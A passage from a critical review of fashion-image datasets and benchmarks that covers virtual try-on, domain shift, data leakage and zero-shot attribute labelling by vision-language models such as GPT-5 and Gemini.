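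The photographs themselves may also differ. The model trained on both sources scored 0.994 for telling African pictures from Western ones, which could be due to the prints or to traces left when Hacheme and Sayouti removed the backgrounds from the African pictures. The captioning model also dates from 2015, and a newer one might have a smaller gap. Even so, the result directly measures how a model trained on DeepFashion performs on clothes that the dataset largely leaves out.

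### When a model can't draw a kurta

The effect of a limited category list is easier to see in virtual try-on. Many try-on models erase part of a photograph and generate the new garment in its place. The usual training datasets, VITON-HD and DressCode, together cover only tops, bottoms and one-piece dresses. A kurta is longer than a top and is worn over trousers, so it fits none of these categories.

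Rout and Sabut (2026), in *LiveMirror*, tried a standard model on kurtas with three different areas erased:

- With the upper body erased, the model shortened the kurta to a shirt.
- With the whole body erased, it drew a dress over bare legs.
- With the upper body and thighs erased, it got the length right but filled the hidden part of the trousers with skin.

Changing the erased area only replaced one mistake with another, which suggests that the model had never learned to combine a long top with trousers.

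They then made training examples from 24,900 shop photographs of people in Indian clothes. Software cut the garment out of each photograph, and the model had to put it back. This needed no human labelling and took 3.2 hours on one graphics card. On a measure designed to match human perception, the average difference between the model's pictures and the real ones fell from 0.137 to 0.077 on IndoFashion and from 0.135 to 0.073 on another dataset. Results for Western tops didn't get worse.

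The model still gave the trousers the wrong colour in 16% to 17% of cases. Rout and Sabut reduced this to between 3% and 4% by running the model twice. They used the first picture to find the hem, then left the trousers below it visible in the second run. Their test had only 200 pairs from each source, but the improvement is large and suggests that a fairly small set of suitable pictures can close this kind of gap.

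### More varied people and garments

Three try-on datasets from 2026 include more variety, but they differ in what they report:

| Dataset | People | Garments | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTONQA | 184 people in nine groups | 80, of eight everyday types | For all nine groups of people |
| Tstars-VTON | 74.9% female, 85% young | 465 types, including accessories | None for groups of people |
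| CURVTON-205K | 41,000 generated people | 200 types, many traditional | For traditional and other garments, not people |

VTONQA's groups cover ethnicity, age and pregnancy as well as gender. Averaged over the 11 systems, the scores range from 48.5 for children to 50.6 for pregnant women, with 50.4 for Black people, 50.3 for white people and 49.9 for Asian people. The systems differ much more from one another, with overall scores from 26 to 66. Wei and colleagues suspect that pregnant women scored well because most of their pictures involved tops, which are easier than trousers.

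The similar scores are encouraging, but with 184 people in total, some groups must be small, so a group's score may depend on a few people's poses or on the garments they happened to get. VTONQA also has no separate group for larger people, so it can't show whether try-on works worse for them.

Tstars-VTON is a benchmark of 1,780 samples that Alibaba built to test its own try-on system. In *Tstars-Tryon 1.0*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the people's gender, age and other characteristics, but report scores only by system and number of garments. They write that their system overcomes limits of body type. Their evidence is a set of chosen examples, including a plus-size woman in a patterned pink dress. They had already tagged the people in the benchmark, so they could probably calculate scores for each group without new labels.

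Bartaula, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) generated the pictures in *CURVTON-205K* instead of collecting them. They wrote a list of attributes covering body shape, cultural style, accessories and visible disabilities, and combined these at random into prompts for an image generator. The same generator made the garments, which include abayas, hanfu and saris, and then dressed the people in them. The researchers used another model to check each result and generated a new picture if it found a mistake. The dataset has 205,000 training examples and 4,500 test examples.

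Several try-on models were scored separately on traditional and other garments. The measure, FID, compares a set of generated pictures with a reference set, and a lower score is better.

| Model | Traditional, before training | Other, before training | Traditional, after training | Other, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOTDiffusion | 29.95 | 17.15 | 14.22 | 13.83 |
| IDM-VTON | 25.55 | 15.15 | 15.75 | 7.98 |
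| DCI-VTON | 18.05 | 25.55 | Not reported | Not reported |

OOTDiffusion and IDM-VTON at first did much worse on traditional garments than on others. Training on CURVTON-205K almost closed the gap for OOTDiffusion, but IDM-VTON's score, where higher is worse, was still about twice as high for traditional garments as for others. DCI-VTON shows the opposite pattern, and Bartaula and colleagues don't explain why.

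Another reason for caution about these two groups of garments is that, on a separate measure of similarity, the image generator scored 0.47 for traditional garments and 0.52 for the others, but 0.77 overall. An average of the two groups can't be higher than both of their scores, so either the groups leave out much of the test set or some of the figures are wrong.

The reference pictures also came from the generator. If it draws a hanfu collar incorrectly and the checks miss the mistake, a model that copies the mistake gets a better score. Tests on real photographs avoid this problem. Adding the generated pictures to real training data improved FID by 4.9 to 8.9 points for four models on StreetTryOn, a set of street photographs. But the garments in StreetTryOn are mostly Western, so this doesn't show that the models now draw real traditional clothes correctly.

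For body shape, Bartaula and colleagues measured only variety. They fitted a 3D body model to the people in each dataset and calculated how much the shapes differed, which gave 0.89 for CURVTON-205K, 0.76 for DressCode and 0.54 for VITON-HD. These figures don't measure how many of the people are large, or whether the models dress large people less accurately, and Bartaula and colleagues warn against treating their analysis as a fairness assessment. Since their prompts specified each person's body shape, they could presumably break down the existing test scores by shape as well.

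## Do models trained on these datasets work on other images?

Zou and colleagues reported that a model trained on their own dataset, FashionAI, to recognise lapels was up to 82% accurate on its test set but only 36% accurate on images from live shop listings. Random guessing would have scored about 20% if the model had five possible answers, as in the public release.

### Why the lapel model failed

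Zou and colleagues give three reasons. A team that collects its images in spring gets mostly spring clothes and few examples of attributes typical of autumn and winter clothes. Sellers write their own product descriptions, so a keyword search finds the garments that sellers chose to describe with that word. Some styles are also rare. The model recognised fewer than 10% of shawl lapels, which curve without a notch.

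Rarity alone probably can't explain the drop. Suppose the model recognised 10% of shawl lapels and 82% of all the others. Its average would fall to 36% only if about 64% of the live images showed shawl lapels, which is implausible for a rare style. The model must have done worse on common lapels too.

The first two reasons are more plausible, but the team didn't test them separately. The test images presumably came from the same searches as the training images, so the team couldn't use them to find what those searches missed. A seller who writes "notched lapel" probably also photographed the lapel clearly, but in a live listing it may be half hidden under a scarf.

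### Retraining on live images

The team's remedy was to add live images to the dataset in rounds:

1. Train the model.
2. Measure its accuracy on the validation set and on live images.
3. Stop if the two differ by less than five percentage points.
4. Otherwise, have people label the live images on which the model had low confidence.
5. Add these to the training and validation sets, and start again.

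Labelling is expensive, so they tested this on only one attribute, the Peter Pan collar, with 1,000 live images. Their chart appears to show these results:

| Round | Accuracy on live images | Accuracy on validation images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

The gap shrank by 61 points, but 11 of those came from the fall in validation accuracy. The model didn't necessarily get worse, because each round added difficult live images to the validation set. But the fall does show a weakness in the stopping rule, which depends only on the gap, so a model with 40% accuracy on both sets would pass.

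The rise from 0.28 to 0.78 may also overstate the improvement. Zou and colleagues don't mention setting aside live images for testing. If they measured accuracy on the same 1,000 images throughout, the model could have gone from 280 correct answers to 780 by memorising 500 images that people had labelled, without improving on new ones. A fairer test would use live images that were not used in training, preferably from other sellers.

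Choosing images by low confidence also misses the mistakes a model makes with high confidence. If the model labels a shawl lapel as notched with high confidence, nobody will correct the label.

### DeepFashion and FashionAI in one test

Zou and colleagues compared models trained on equal-sized parts of DeepFashion and FashionAI. Each model had 3,576 training images for *sleeveless*, 4,207 for *V-neck* and 1,455 for *shirt collar*. The FashionAI model did better on all three, on a test set drawn equally from both datasets. Only the combined accuracy was reported, so the results don't show how well each model works on the other dataset's images.

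A combined score can hide a large drop. For example, a model that scores 95% on images from its own dataset and 65% on images from the other averages 80%. It would rank above a model that scores 80% and 70%, which averages 75%, even though its accuracy drops by 30 points on unfamiliar images rather than 10. Separate scores for the two halves would have shown how well the models work on other images.

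### What pretraining on iMaterialist showed

Guo and colleagues tested whether iMaterialist is a good starting point for other tasks. They trained the same kind of network on one dataset (pretraining), then continued training it on another.

One target was the clean part of Clothing1M, a dataset of about a million shop photographs in 14 categories. Most of its labels are noisy, but people checked the labels on 50,000 training images. The other target was DeepFashion's category task, where a prediction counts as correct if the right category is among the model's top three guesses.

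| Pretraining | Pretraining images | Accuracy on Clothing1M's clean part | Top-3 accuracy on DeepFashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 74.9% | 87.3% |
| DeepFashion | 209,222 | 76.4% | 85.4% (no other dataset) |
| Clothing1M | About 1 million | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| iMaterialist | 1,012,947 | 78.9% | 88.2% |

iMaterialist did best on both, but the table can't tell us whether its size or its labels made the difference. It has almost five times as many images as DeepFashion, and the labels differ as well. Clothing1M is about the same size, but it has noisier labels and only one of 14 categories per image, while iMaterialist has 228 attributes. Even that comparison therefore mixes the accuracy of the labels with how much they describe.

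To separate these effects, researchers could pretrain one model on a random fifth of iMaterialist, another on the full dataset with some labels deliberately corrupted, and a third on the full dataset with only a few broad categories.

Although ImageNet is a general image collection, pretraining on it worked better for DeepFashion than pretraining on Clothing1M. Guo and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is label noise in Clothing1M. When a model was trained on the dataset's clean images, its predictions matched only 72.7% of the labels on the full set. The second is that 21 of ImageNet's categories also occur in DeepFashion. After ImageNet pretraining, the model's top prediction was correct for 73.8% of images in the shared categories and 60.5% in the rest.

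The second explanation needs a further check, because the shared categories may be easier than the others. If so, a model pretrained on Clothing1M would also do better on them, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the network dates from 2015. They also measure something different from the lapel test. Every model was trained on tens of thousands of labelled images from the target dataset before the test, so the scores don't show how well it would have done without that training.

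### Searching one dataset with a model trained on another

In *A Strong Baseline for Fashion Retrieval with Person Re-Identification Models*, Wieczorek, Michalowski and colleagues (2020) trained a model to match customers' photographs with shop photographs of the same item, once on DeepFashion and once on Street2Shop, a similar dataset. They then tested each version on the other dataset's test set without further training.

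| Training set | Test set | Correct first result | Correct result in the first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street2Shop | Street2Shop | 53.7% | 73.6% |
| DeepFashion | Street2Shop | 37.7% | 53.3% |
| DeepFashion | DeepFashion | 37.8% | 77.2% |
| Street2Shop | DeepFashion | 18.6% | 47.2% |

When tested on Street2Shop, a model trained on DeepFashion returned about 30% fewer correct first results than one trained on Street2Shop. When tested on DeepFashion, a model trained on Street2Shop returned about half as many as one trained on DeepFashion. Wieczorek and colleagues suspect that the datasets' contents differ too much, since DeepFashion's search task has three broad types of clothing and Street2Shop has 11 categories, including bags, belts and eyewear.

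This is good evidence that changing the dataset matters even when the task stays the same. Different label definitions can't explain much of the drop, because a correct result here is a photograph of the same item, whereas they could explain it with necklines. The model still learned something useful about clothes in general, or it would have found far fewer matches among unfamiliar pictures.

### FashionFail: clothes without a wearer

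Velioglu, Chan and Hammer (2024), in *FashionFail*, found that models trained on Fashionpedia did very badly on product photographs that look easy, such as one shoe on a white background. They collected photographs from Adidas's website and removed those that showed any part of a person or more than one item. Software labelled the rest, and people rejected incorrect labels. This left 2,495 images, with 1,001 for testing.

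The score below is average precision for finding and naming items, out of 100. A prediction counts as correct only if the category is right and the box overlaps the true box closely enough. Common categories have more weight in the score.

| Model | Fashionpedia | FashionFail |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-Mask R-CNN | 66.6 | 21.0 |
| Fashionformer | 72.4 | 22.2 |

Item size is also part of the problem, along with the absence of a wearer. A shoe usually takes up little of the picture in Fashionpedia but fills much of the frame in FashionFail. In one example, Velioglu and colleagues varied the size of the item and the amount of background, and the model succeeded only when both were right. Categories whose size differed most between the datasets also tended to have the largest drops in performance. The models did better on coats and trousers, which take up a similar share of the picture in both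 datasets.

Shoes make up 33% of FashionFail, so a model that misses every shoe loses about a third of the available score. A shop selling mainly coats might see a much smaller drop. All the pictures come from one brand, and the test measures only whether a model finds garments, not whether it gets their attributes right. But Attribute-Mask R-CNN predicts attributes for the items it detects, so a shoe it misses presumably gets none.

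The team tried to fix the problem by cropping Fashionpedia's training pictures more tightly and varying their size. Their model scored 24.0 on FashionFail, compared with 18.3 and 14.4 for versions of the two existing models that used a similar network. Its score on Fashionpedia hardly changed. The model still failed on most product photographs.

Training on 1,344 FashionFail images raised the score to 93.4, which suggests that a small number of suitable images can help more than clever cropping. The score may be inflated, though, because photographs of the same product could be in both the training and test sets. Before the automatic labelling, the team had 5,795 usable photographs from an initial 2,500 products, so some products had several. They describe balancing the categories between the two sets but don't mention keeping photographs of one product together.

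FashionFail shows that training on difficult street photographs doesn't prepare a model for every picture that looks easier. It isn't direct evidence against FashionAI, which includes clothes laid flat as well as clothes worn by models.

### LookBench: newer pictures

Another problem with older test sets is that recent models may have been trained on their images. In *LookBench*, Gao, Xue and colleagues (2026) say the web pictures used to train general image models probably overlap with DeepFashion and similar datasets, though they don't measure the overlap. They built a search test from recent web images and recorded when they downloaded each one, so researchers can leave out pictures collected before a model's training ended. The download date is an imperfect guide, because an old photograph can reappear on a new page.

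A search counts as correct if the first result matches the garment's category and all of its labelled attributes. The test includes 1,011 searches with product photographs and 1,000 with street photographs:

| Model | Product photographs | Street photographs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR-Pro | 69.1% | 62.4% | 6.7 |
| GR-Lite | 68.7% | 60.1% | 8.6 |
| Marqo-FashionCLIP | 66.4% | 56.9% | 9.5 |
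| DINOv3 ViT-L | 54.7% | 37.4% | 17.3 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 52.8% | 29.3% | 23.6 |

The first three models had extra training on fashion or shopping images, while the last two are general image models. All 15 models in the full test did worse on street photographs than on product photographs, but fashion training seems to reduce the gap. GR-Lite is the clearest example because it started as DINOv3 ViT-L. After fashion training, it scored 14 points higher on product photographs and 23 points higher on street photographs, although it also used larger images in the test.

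Training on more fashion images helped only up to a point. GR-Pro's score on street photographs rose from 54.5% with 0.59 million training images to 62.4% with 6.5 million, then fell slightly with 11.6 and 21.8 million. The network and training settings stayed the same throughout this comparison, unlike in the iMaterialist experiments.

The results also varied a lot between garments. On product photographs, GR-Pro got 79.3% of blouses right but only 39.7% of sweatshirts. On street photographs, it got 78.4% of skirts and 43.4% of coats right.

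LookBench says little about DeepFashion on its own, since DeepFashion and DeepFashion2 supplied only about 5% of GR-Pro's training images. It has some weaknesses as a test, too:

- Gensmo.ai, the company behind it, also made GR-Pro and GR-Lite, which came first and second.
- About 94% of the images in each search collection are wrong answers from an older dataset, Fashion200K. A model that can tell the new pictures from the old ones could rule out most of the wrong answers without looking at the clothes.
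- An AI model assigned the attributes, and a second one judged about 93% of them correct on 200 items. If errors are independent, an item with five attributes has only a 70% chance (0.93⁵) of having all five right. The check also ignored missing attributes, like the DeepFashion team's check of positive labels.

GR-Pro scored 88.7% on Fashion200K and 67.4% over all of LookBench. The two scores aren't comparable because LookBench has a different task and a strict scoring rule, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of having seen the older test before.

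### The same product in training and testing

A test can also be too easy when photographs of the same product are in both the training and test sets, a form of data leakage. A model may recognise a particular dress by its print, or by the wearer and background, and repeat the labels it learned for that dress. The model then appears better at recognising attributes such as necklines than it is.

Splitting a fashion dataset at random, image by image, would cause a great deal of it. If 80% of DeepFashion's In-Shop images went into training, the chance that none of the other photographs of a test item (5.6 on average) was among them would be

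0.2^5.6 ≈ 0.0001

If the images were split at random, almost every test picture would show a garment from the training set. Putting all photographs of a product on the same side of the split prevents this. Mitra did this for the full-body test from DeepFashion-MultiModal, whose 5,000 images show 1,751 groups of products, but didn't measure how much a random split would have raised the scores.

PETA, the pedestrian dataset, has a similar problem. Its makers assigned pictures to training and testing at random, so many test pictures differ from training pictures only in pose or background. *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition as Label-Balanced Multi-Label Learning* describes the resulting scores as significantly overestimated. PA100k avoids this by keeping all pictures of one person in the same set.

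Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, measured the effect on general photographs. They looked for ImageNet validation images that were nearly identical to training images, and tested a standard network on them:

| Validation images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 80.4% |
| Near-copies with the same label as in training | 96.1% |
| Near-copies with a different label | 31.0% |

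The network evidently memorized the training labels, even when they differed from the test labels. Some of the difference may also arise because a picture that received two different labels is probably ambiguous.

Leakage has little effect on an overall score if few images are involved. In another test by Ramos and colleagues, a model trained on web images scored 67.7% on near-copies and 54.2% overall. Removing the near-copies, which made up less than 5% of the test images, lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points. A random split of shop photographs could affect nearly every test image, but the effect on each should be smaller because two views of a dress are less alike than near-copies.

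DeepFashion's attribute labels could make leakage inflate test scores more. Photographs of one item on a shop's site probably share the same product text, so their labels omit the same attributes. If that text didn't mention sleeves, a model that recognised the item could correctly predict that the sleeve label was missing.

The benefit would be smaller in iMaterialist. Guo and colleagues picked the validation and test images at random and don't mention keeping products separate from the training set. But people relabelled those images, so a model that had memorized a product's training labels would still miss any attributes the relabelling added.

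Leakage might explain part of FashionAI's lapel result. Zou and colleagues removed near-duplicates before labelling, but different photographs of the same coat may have remained. If these were split between the training and test sets, the 82% was too high, and the true drop on live images was smaller than 46 points.

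## Do general vision-language models still depend on these datasets?

A shop no longer needs thousands of labelled pictures to tag its clothes. It can send each photograph to a general vision-language model such as GPT-5 or Gemini, with a list of attributes and their possible values, and ask which apply. This is called zero-shot labelling because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. But researchers often use the labels in DeepFashion or iMaterialist as the correct answers when they test these models.

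### FashionCLIP, the specialised approach

An earlier approach was to adapt CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP turns a picture and a text into a list of 512 numbers each, and training makes the lists similar if the picture and text belong together. To classify a garment, CLIP compares its picture with a text for each possible label, such as "shirt" or "shoes", and chooses the label whose list is most similar to the picture's.

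*Contrastive language and vision learning of general fashion concepts* (Chia, Attanasio and colleagues, 2022) introduced FashionCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on about 700,000 products from Farfetch. On 4,000 DeepFashion images in 50 categories, FashionCLIP had an F1 of 0.47 (weighted towards common categories), compared with 0.45 for CLIP. Version 2.0 reached 0.62, according to the model's public description, *Fashion CLIP* (2023). This version started from a CLIP model trained on five times as much general data, which already scored 0.58, so most of the improvement didn't come from fashion pictures.

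FashionCLIP needs no attribute labels, but it still learns from a shop's product text. If Farfetch's text for a striped shirt doesn't mention stripes, training lowers the match between the shirt's image and other products' texts that do. According to the model's description, phrases such as "blue shoes for a woman" link clothes to gender, and the model works best on centred products against a white background.

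Companies still use specialised models of this kind. *VL-CLIP* (Giahi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Walmart uses for recommendations, where it raised the click rate by 18.6%. Other systems combine specialised and general models. In a baseline from *Autonomous Fashion Outfit Composition via Unified Aesthetic Foresight Model* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash describes the items missing from an outfit and FashionCLIP searches for matching products.

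### GPT-5 and Gemini on 18 attributes

Shukla and Sonalkar's *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (January 2026) tests seven general models on 5,000 images from DeepFashion-MultiModal, a hand-labelled dataset derived from DeepFashion. Twelve of the 18 attributes cover shape and accessories, such as neckline and hat. The other six are the fabric and pattern of the upper, lower and outer garments. All but two attributes can be labelled "not applicable", for example coat fabric when there is no coat.

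They calculated three scores:

- **Whole task:** F1 for each possible value, including "not applicable", averaged within each attribute and then across all 18.
- **Applicability:** F1 for deciding whether the answer is "not applicable".
- **Visible attributes:** macro-F1 on only those images where the attribute has a value.

| Model | Whole task | Applicability | Visible attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
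| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.0% | 34.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 37.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 22.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 58.0% | 22.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.4% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.7% | 19.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 53.2% | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| FashionCLIP with trained classifiers | 20.8% | 17.1% | 17.2% |

The difference between the top two is small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval is 58.1% to 69.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.8% to 66.8% for GPT-5.

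Along with the picture, each prompt to the general models included a line such as "A women's dress photographed from front view", which the team took from the image's filename. A model could use the words "women's" and "dress" to guess what such an outfit usually includes. The paper doesn't report the general models' scores without this line, so we don't know how much it helped.

### "No" or "not applicable"?

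The paper interprets the low applicability scores as a sign that models tend to name values for attributes that aren't visible. That may be right, but F1 is also low if a model answers "not applicable" too often, and the paper doesn't report precision and recall separately.

The prompt may have caused some of the mistakes. Models are supposed to answer "NA" when an item "doesn't exist or is not visible", but for hats they can also answer "no". Both answers fit a bare-headed woman, but the dataset uses "no" for her and "NA" for a picture that cuts off her head. Gemini 2.5 Pro's applicability score was 0.24 for the shape group, which includes the accessories, but 0.51 for both fabric and pattern, where "no" isn't an option.

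The paper's formula for scoring visible attributes includes "not applicable" as a class in the average, even though that answer is never correct on these images and so always scores zero. A perfect model would therefore get only 67% for hats, where the classes are yes, no and not applicable, and an average of 77% for the shape group. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79% on that group, so the team can't have applied the formula exactly as printed.

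GPT-5 was the best model on applicability but did poorly on visible attributes, possibly because of how the scoring software treats "not applicable" answers. The software probably counts that label only if the model used it at least once on these images. If so, a single "not applicable" answer could lower an otherwise perfect model's hat score by a third.

### Is the gain really threefold?

The paper calls the 64.0% a threefold improvement over FashionCLIP's 20.8%. For this baseline, the team left FashionCLIP unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier for each attribute on its output, using 9,000 labelled images.

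A score of 20.8% is no better than guessing. If a model chooses at random among C values, its macro-F1 is at most about 1/C, which is 50% for an attribute with two values and 12.5% for one with eight. Over these 18 attributes, the average is

(1/C₁ + 1/C₂ + … + 1/C₁₈) / 18 ≈ 23.7%

Always giving the most common answer can't beat this either. It would be strange if the classifiers had learned almost nothing from 9,000 examples. Chia and colleagues trained a similar linear classifier to predict Farfetch's categories from FashionCLIP's output. It scored 0.90 on Farfetch products and 0.44 on DeepFashion images, although it wasn't trained on any DeepFashion images.

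The full-body test in Mitra's benchmark of September 2026 uses the same dataset and the same three kinds of score, but its result for FashionCLIP is very different:

| | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FashionCLIP version | Not stated | 2.0 |
| Test images | 5,000 | 5,000 (a different selection) |
| Products kept out of both training and test sets at once | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Whole task | 20.8% | 59.4% |
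| Applicability | 17.1% | 60.9% |
| Visible attributes | 17.2% | 49.7% |

The version of FashionCLIP probably doesn't explain the gap. Version 2.0 came out in March 2023, so the January baseline may have used it too, and it improved the DeepFashion category score by only 0.14. Data leakage doesn't explain the gap either, because Mitra's split guarded against leakage. Mitra also trained linear classifiers on the output of Hopit AI's own encoder. They used 1,000 images, a ninth as many as the January baseline, and scored 45.3%, more than twice the baseline's score.

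It is not certain which model scored 59.4%. Mitra's paper names FashionCLIP 2.0 and Hopit AI's company page names FashionCLIP, but Hopit AI's description of its full-body model says the comparison system was based on FashionSigLIP, another specialised model. Hopit AI is unlikely to have exaggerated the score, since it sells a competing product and a higher score for a rival makes its own lead look smaller.

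The January baseline therefore probably contains a mistake, perhaps labels matched with the wrong images, so the threefold gain isn't credible. But we can't conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.0%) is better than FashionCLIP (59.4%). Mitra warns that the two sets of results aren't comparable, because the January team didn't release the list of images in its split.

Without any examples, the best general models seem to do roughly as well on the whole task as simple classifiers trained on thousands of labelled images, which makes them useful to a shop that has no labels. The trained classifiers appear to be much better at judging whether an attribute applies, scoring 60.9% against GPT-5's 37.1%. They can learn from labelled examples when this dataset's annotators chose "no" and when they chose "not applicable". Running the general models on Mitra's images would give a proper comparison, and would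 cost about $64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the January prices.

### Older and newer models

Shukla and Sonalkar (2025), in *Can GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Predict Fine-Grained Fashion Product Attributes?*, had already tested two cheaper models on 1,000 images from the same dataset. In their test, the models received only the image and the instructions, with no line about gender or garment type.

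| Settings | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| More varied answers | 49.7% | 37.3% |
| More predictable answers | 56.8% | 43.3% |

Changing the settings raised macro-F1 by 6 or 7 points, more than twice the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in the later test.

Some of the errors may have come from the answer format. The models had to give their 12 shape answers as a row of code numbers, so skipping one would shift all the answers after it. GPT-4o mini scored 15% on neckline, the tenth in the row, which is about what guessing among seven values would give. In the later test, the models answered in words instead. The prompt and the images also changed, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

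Newer models have replaced all of these, but nobody appears to have published a full test of them on fashion attributes. Mitra started one with Gemini 3.5 Flash but stopped after 100 images because the model had failed a predefined rule, and the paper gives no score for it.

Newer models have improved at other visual tasks. On three measures in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a general test of things that vision-language models tend to get wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35, 60 and 60, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66, 82 and 84. GPT-5.5 also did much better than GPT-5. Newer models would probably do better on clothes too, but only where the dataset's label is correct and the prompt explains what the label means.

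### The old labels as the answer key

A label scheme can limit a model's score. DeepFashion-MultiModal's fabric options are denim, cotton, leather, furry, knitted, chiffon and other. A cotton jumper is both cotton and knitted, but only one answer counts as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored just 46.9% on the fabric of upper garments. The January paper suggests that models struggle to see fine differences between fabrics, but overlapping options may be part of the reason.

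The list of options can also change between tests. In 2025, the options for glasses included eyeglasses and sunglasses. The 2026 prompt left out eyeglasses, so it had no correct answer for someone wearing them.

iMaterialist's labels have become an answer key as well. Berlia (2026), in *Fashion Florence*, trained a small vision-language model on 3,688 iMaterialist images and compared it with two general models:

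| | Fashion Florence | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category accuracy | 94.6% | 89.3% | 87.4% |
| Material accuracy | 63.0% | 43.3% | Not reported |
| Style F1 | 0.753 | 0.398 | 0.612 |

Gemini labelled only 200 of the 461 test images. Fashion Florence's large lead on style is hard to interpret, because Berlia derived most of the style tags from iMaterialist's categories by fixed rules. Every blazer counts as "classic" and "workwear", however casual it looks. Fashion Florence could learn these rules from its training images, but a general model that correctly called a blazer casual would lose points. Berlia acknowledges that this makes the evaluation partly circular.

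The rules don't explain all of Fashion Florence's score. A baseline that gave each garment the most common style tags for its correct category scored 0.519, so the model must have learned something beyond the category. But this doesn't show that it recognises style better than Gemini does, since iMaterialist's own style labels were also used to create the tags. People would have to label the style of the test images independently to settle that.

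A test's answer key can favour some models even if nobody writes rules that favour them. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) found that the Fashion200K search test favours models trained on the same product captions. With new relevance judgements, the paper's own model beat Marqo-FashionSigLIP on every measure. The model's developers had an interest in that result, but rejudging two other tests in the same way did not change their rankings.

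Some researchers have built new test sets. For *NGL* (2026), they picked and labelled 164 pictures of real garments and found that GPT-5 could identify details such as the type of cuff or the position of a slit in a skirt. *Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale* (2026) introduces a test of 3,000 samples covering men's shirts, women's tops, handbags and trainers. These tests avoid the old labels, but they still make models choose from a fixed list, so the results depend on how people defined attributes such as neckline.

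General models can now write the labels. At January 2026 prices, labelling iMaterialist's million training images for 18 attributes would cost about $13,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or $600 with Flash-Lite. This could fill many gaps, but it could also add new errors. For *OpenVTON-Bench* (2026), a virtual try-on benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the garment descriptions and was told to use definite language about fabric. It had to name a fabric even if the picture didn't show what it was, whereas Fashionpedia's experts could say "not sure".

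### Do the labels depend on the wearer?

Nobody appears to have tested whether models such as GPT-5 and Gemini label clothing attributes equally well for people of different skin tones, genders or body sizes. Among the closest studies, *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) compares how often models answer "yes" to questions such as whether a person is polite, across ten skin tones. *VisBias* (2025) compares the words models use to describe different groups and finds "tie", "suit" and "shirt" among the words typical of descriptions of men. The men in the pictures may have been wearing these items, but the study doesn't check whether the words were correct.

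A test by gender would need few new labels, since the January team already had a gender label for each image from its filename. The team could also change "women's" to "men's" in the prompt and keep the same picture. If the model then gave a different neckline or fabric, it would be relying on the gender in the prompt.

Skin tone would be harder to test. If the 5,000 images had the same mix of skin tones as DeepFashion's In-Shop photographs, only about 23 would fall in the darkest band, too few for a precise comparison. Testing body size would first require collecting the wearers' measurements.

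Such a test should also count the pictures that a model refuses to label. Gemini's safety filters blocked 14 of the January images, and the team excluded these for all models without reporting who or what they showed. Fourteen images hardly affect an average, but if the filters blocked some groups of people or kinds of clothes more often than others, leaving those images out would hide the difference.
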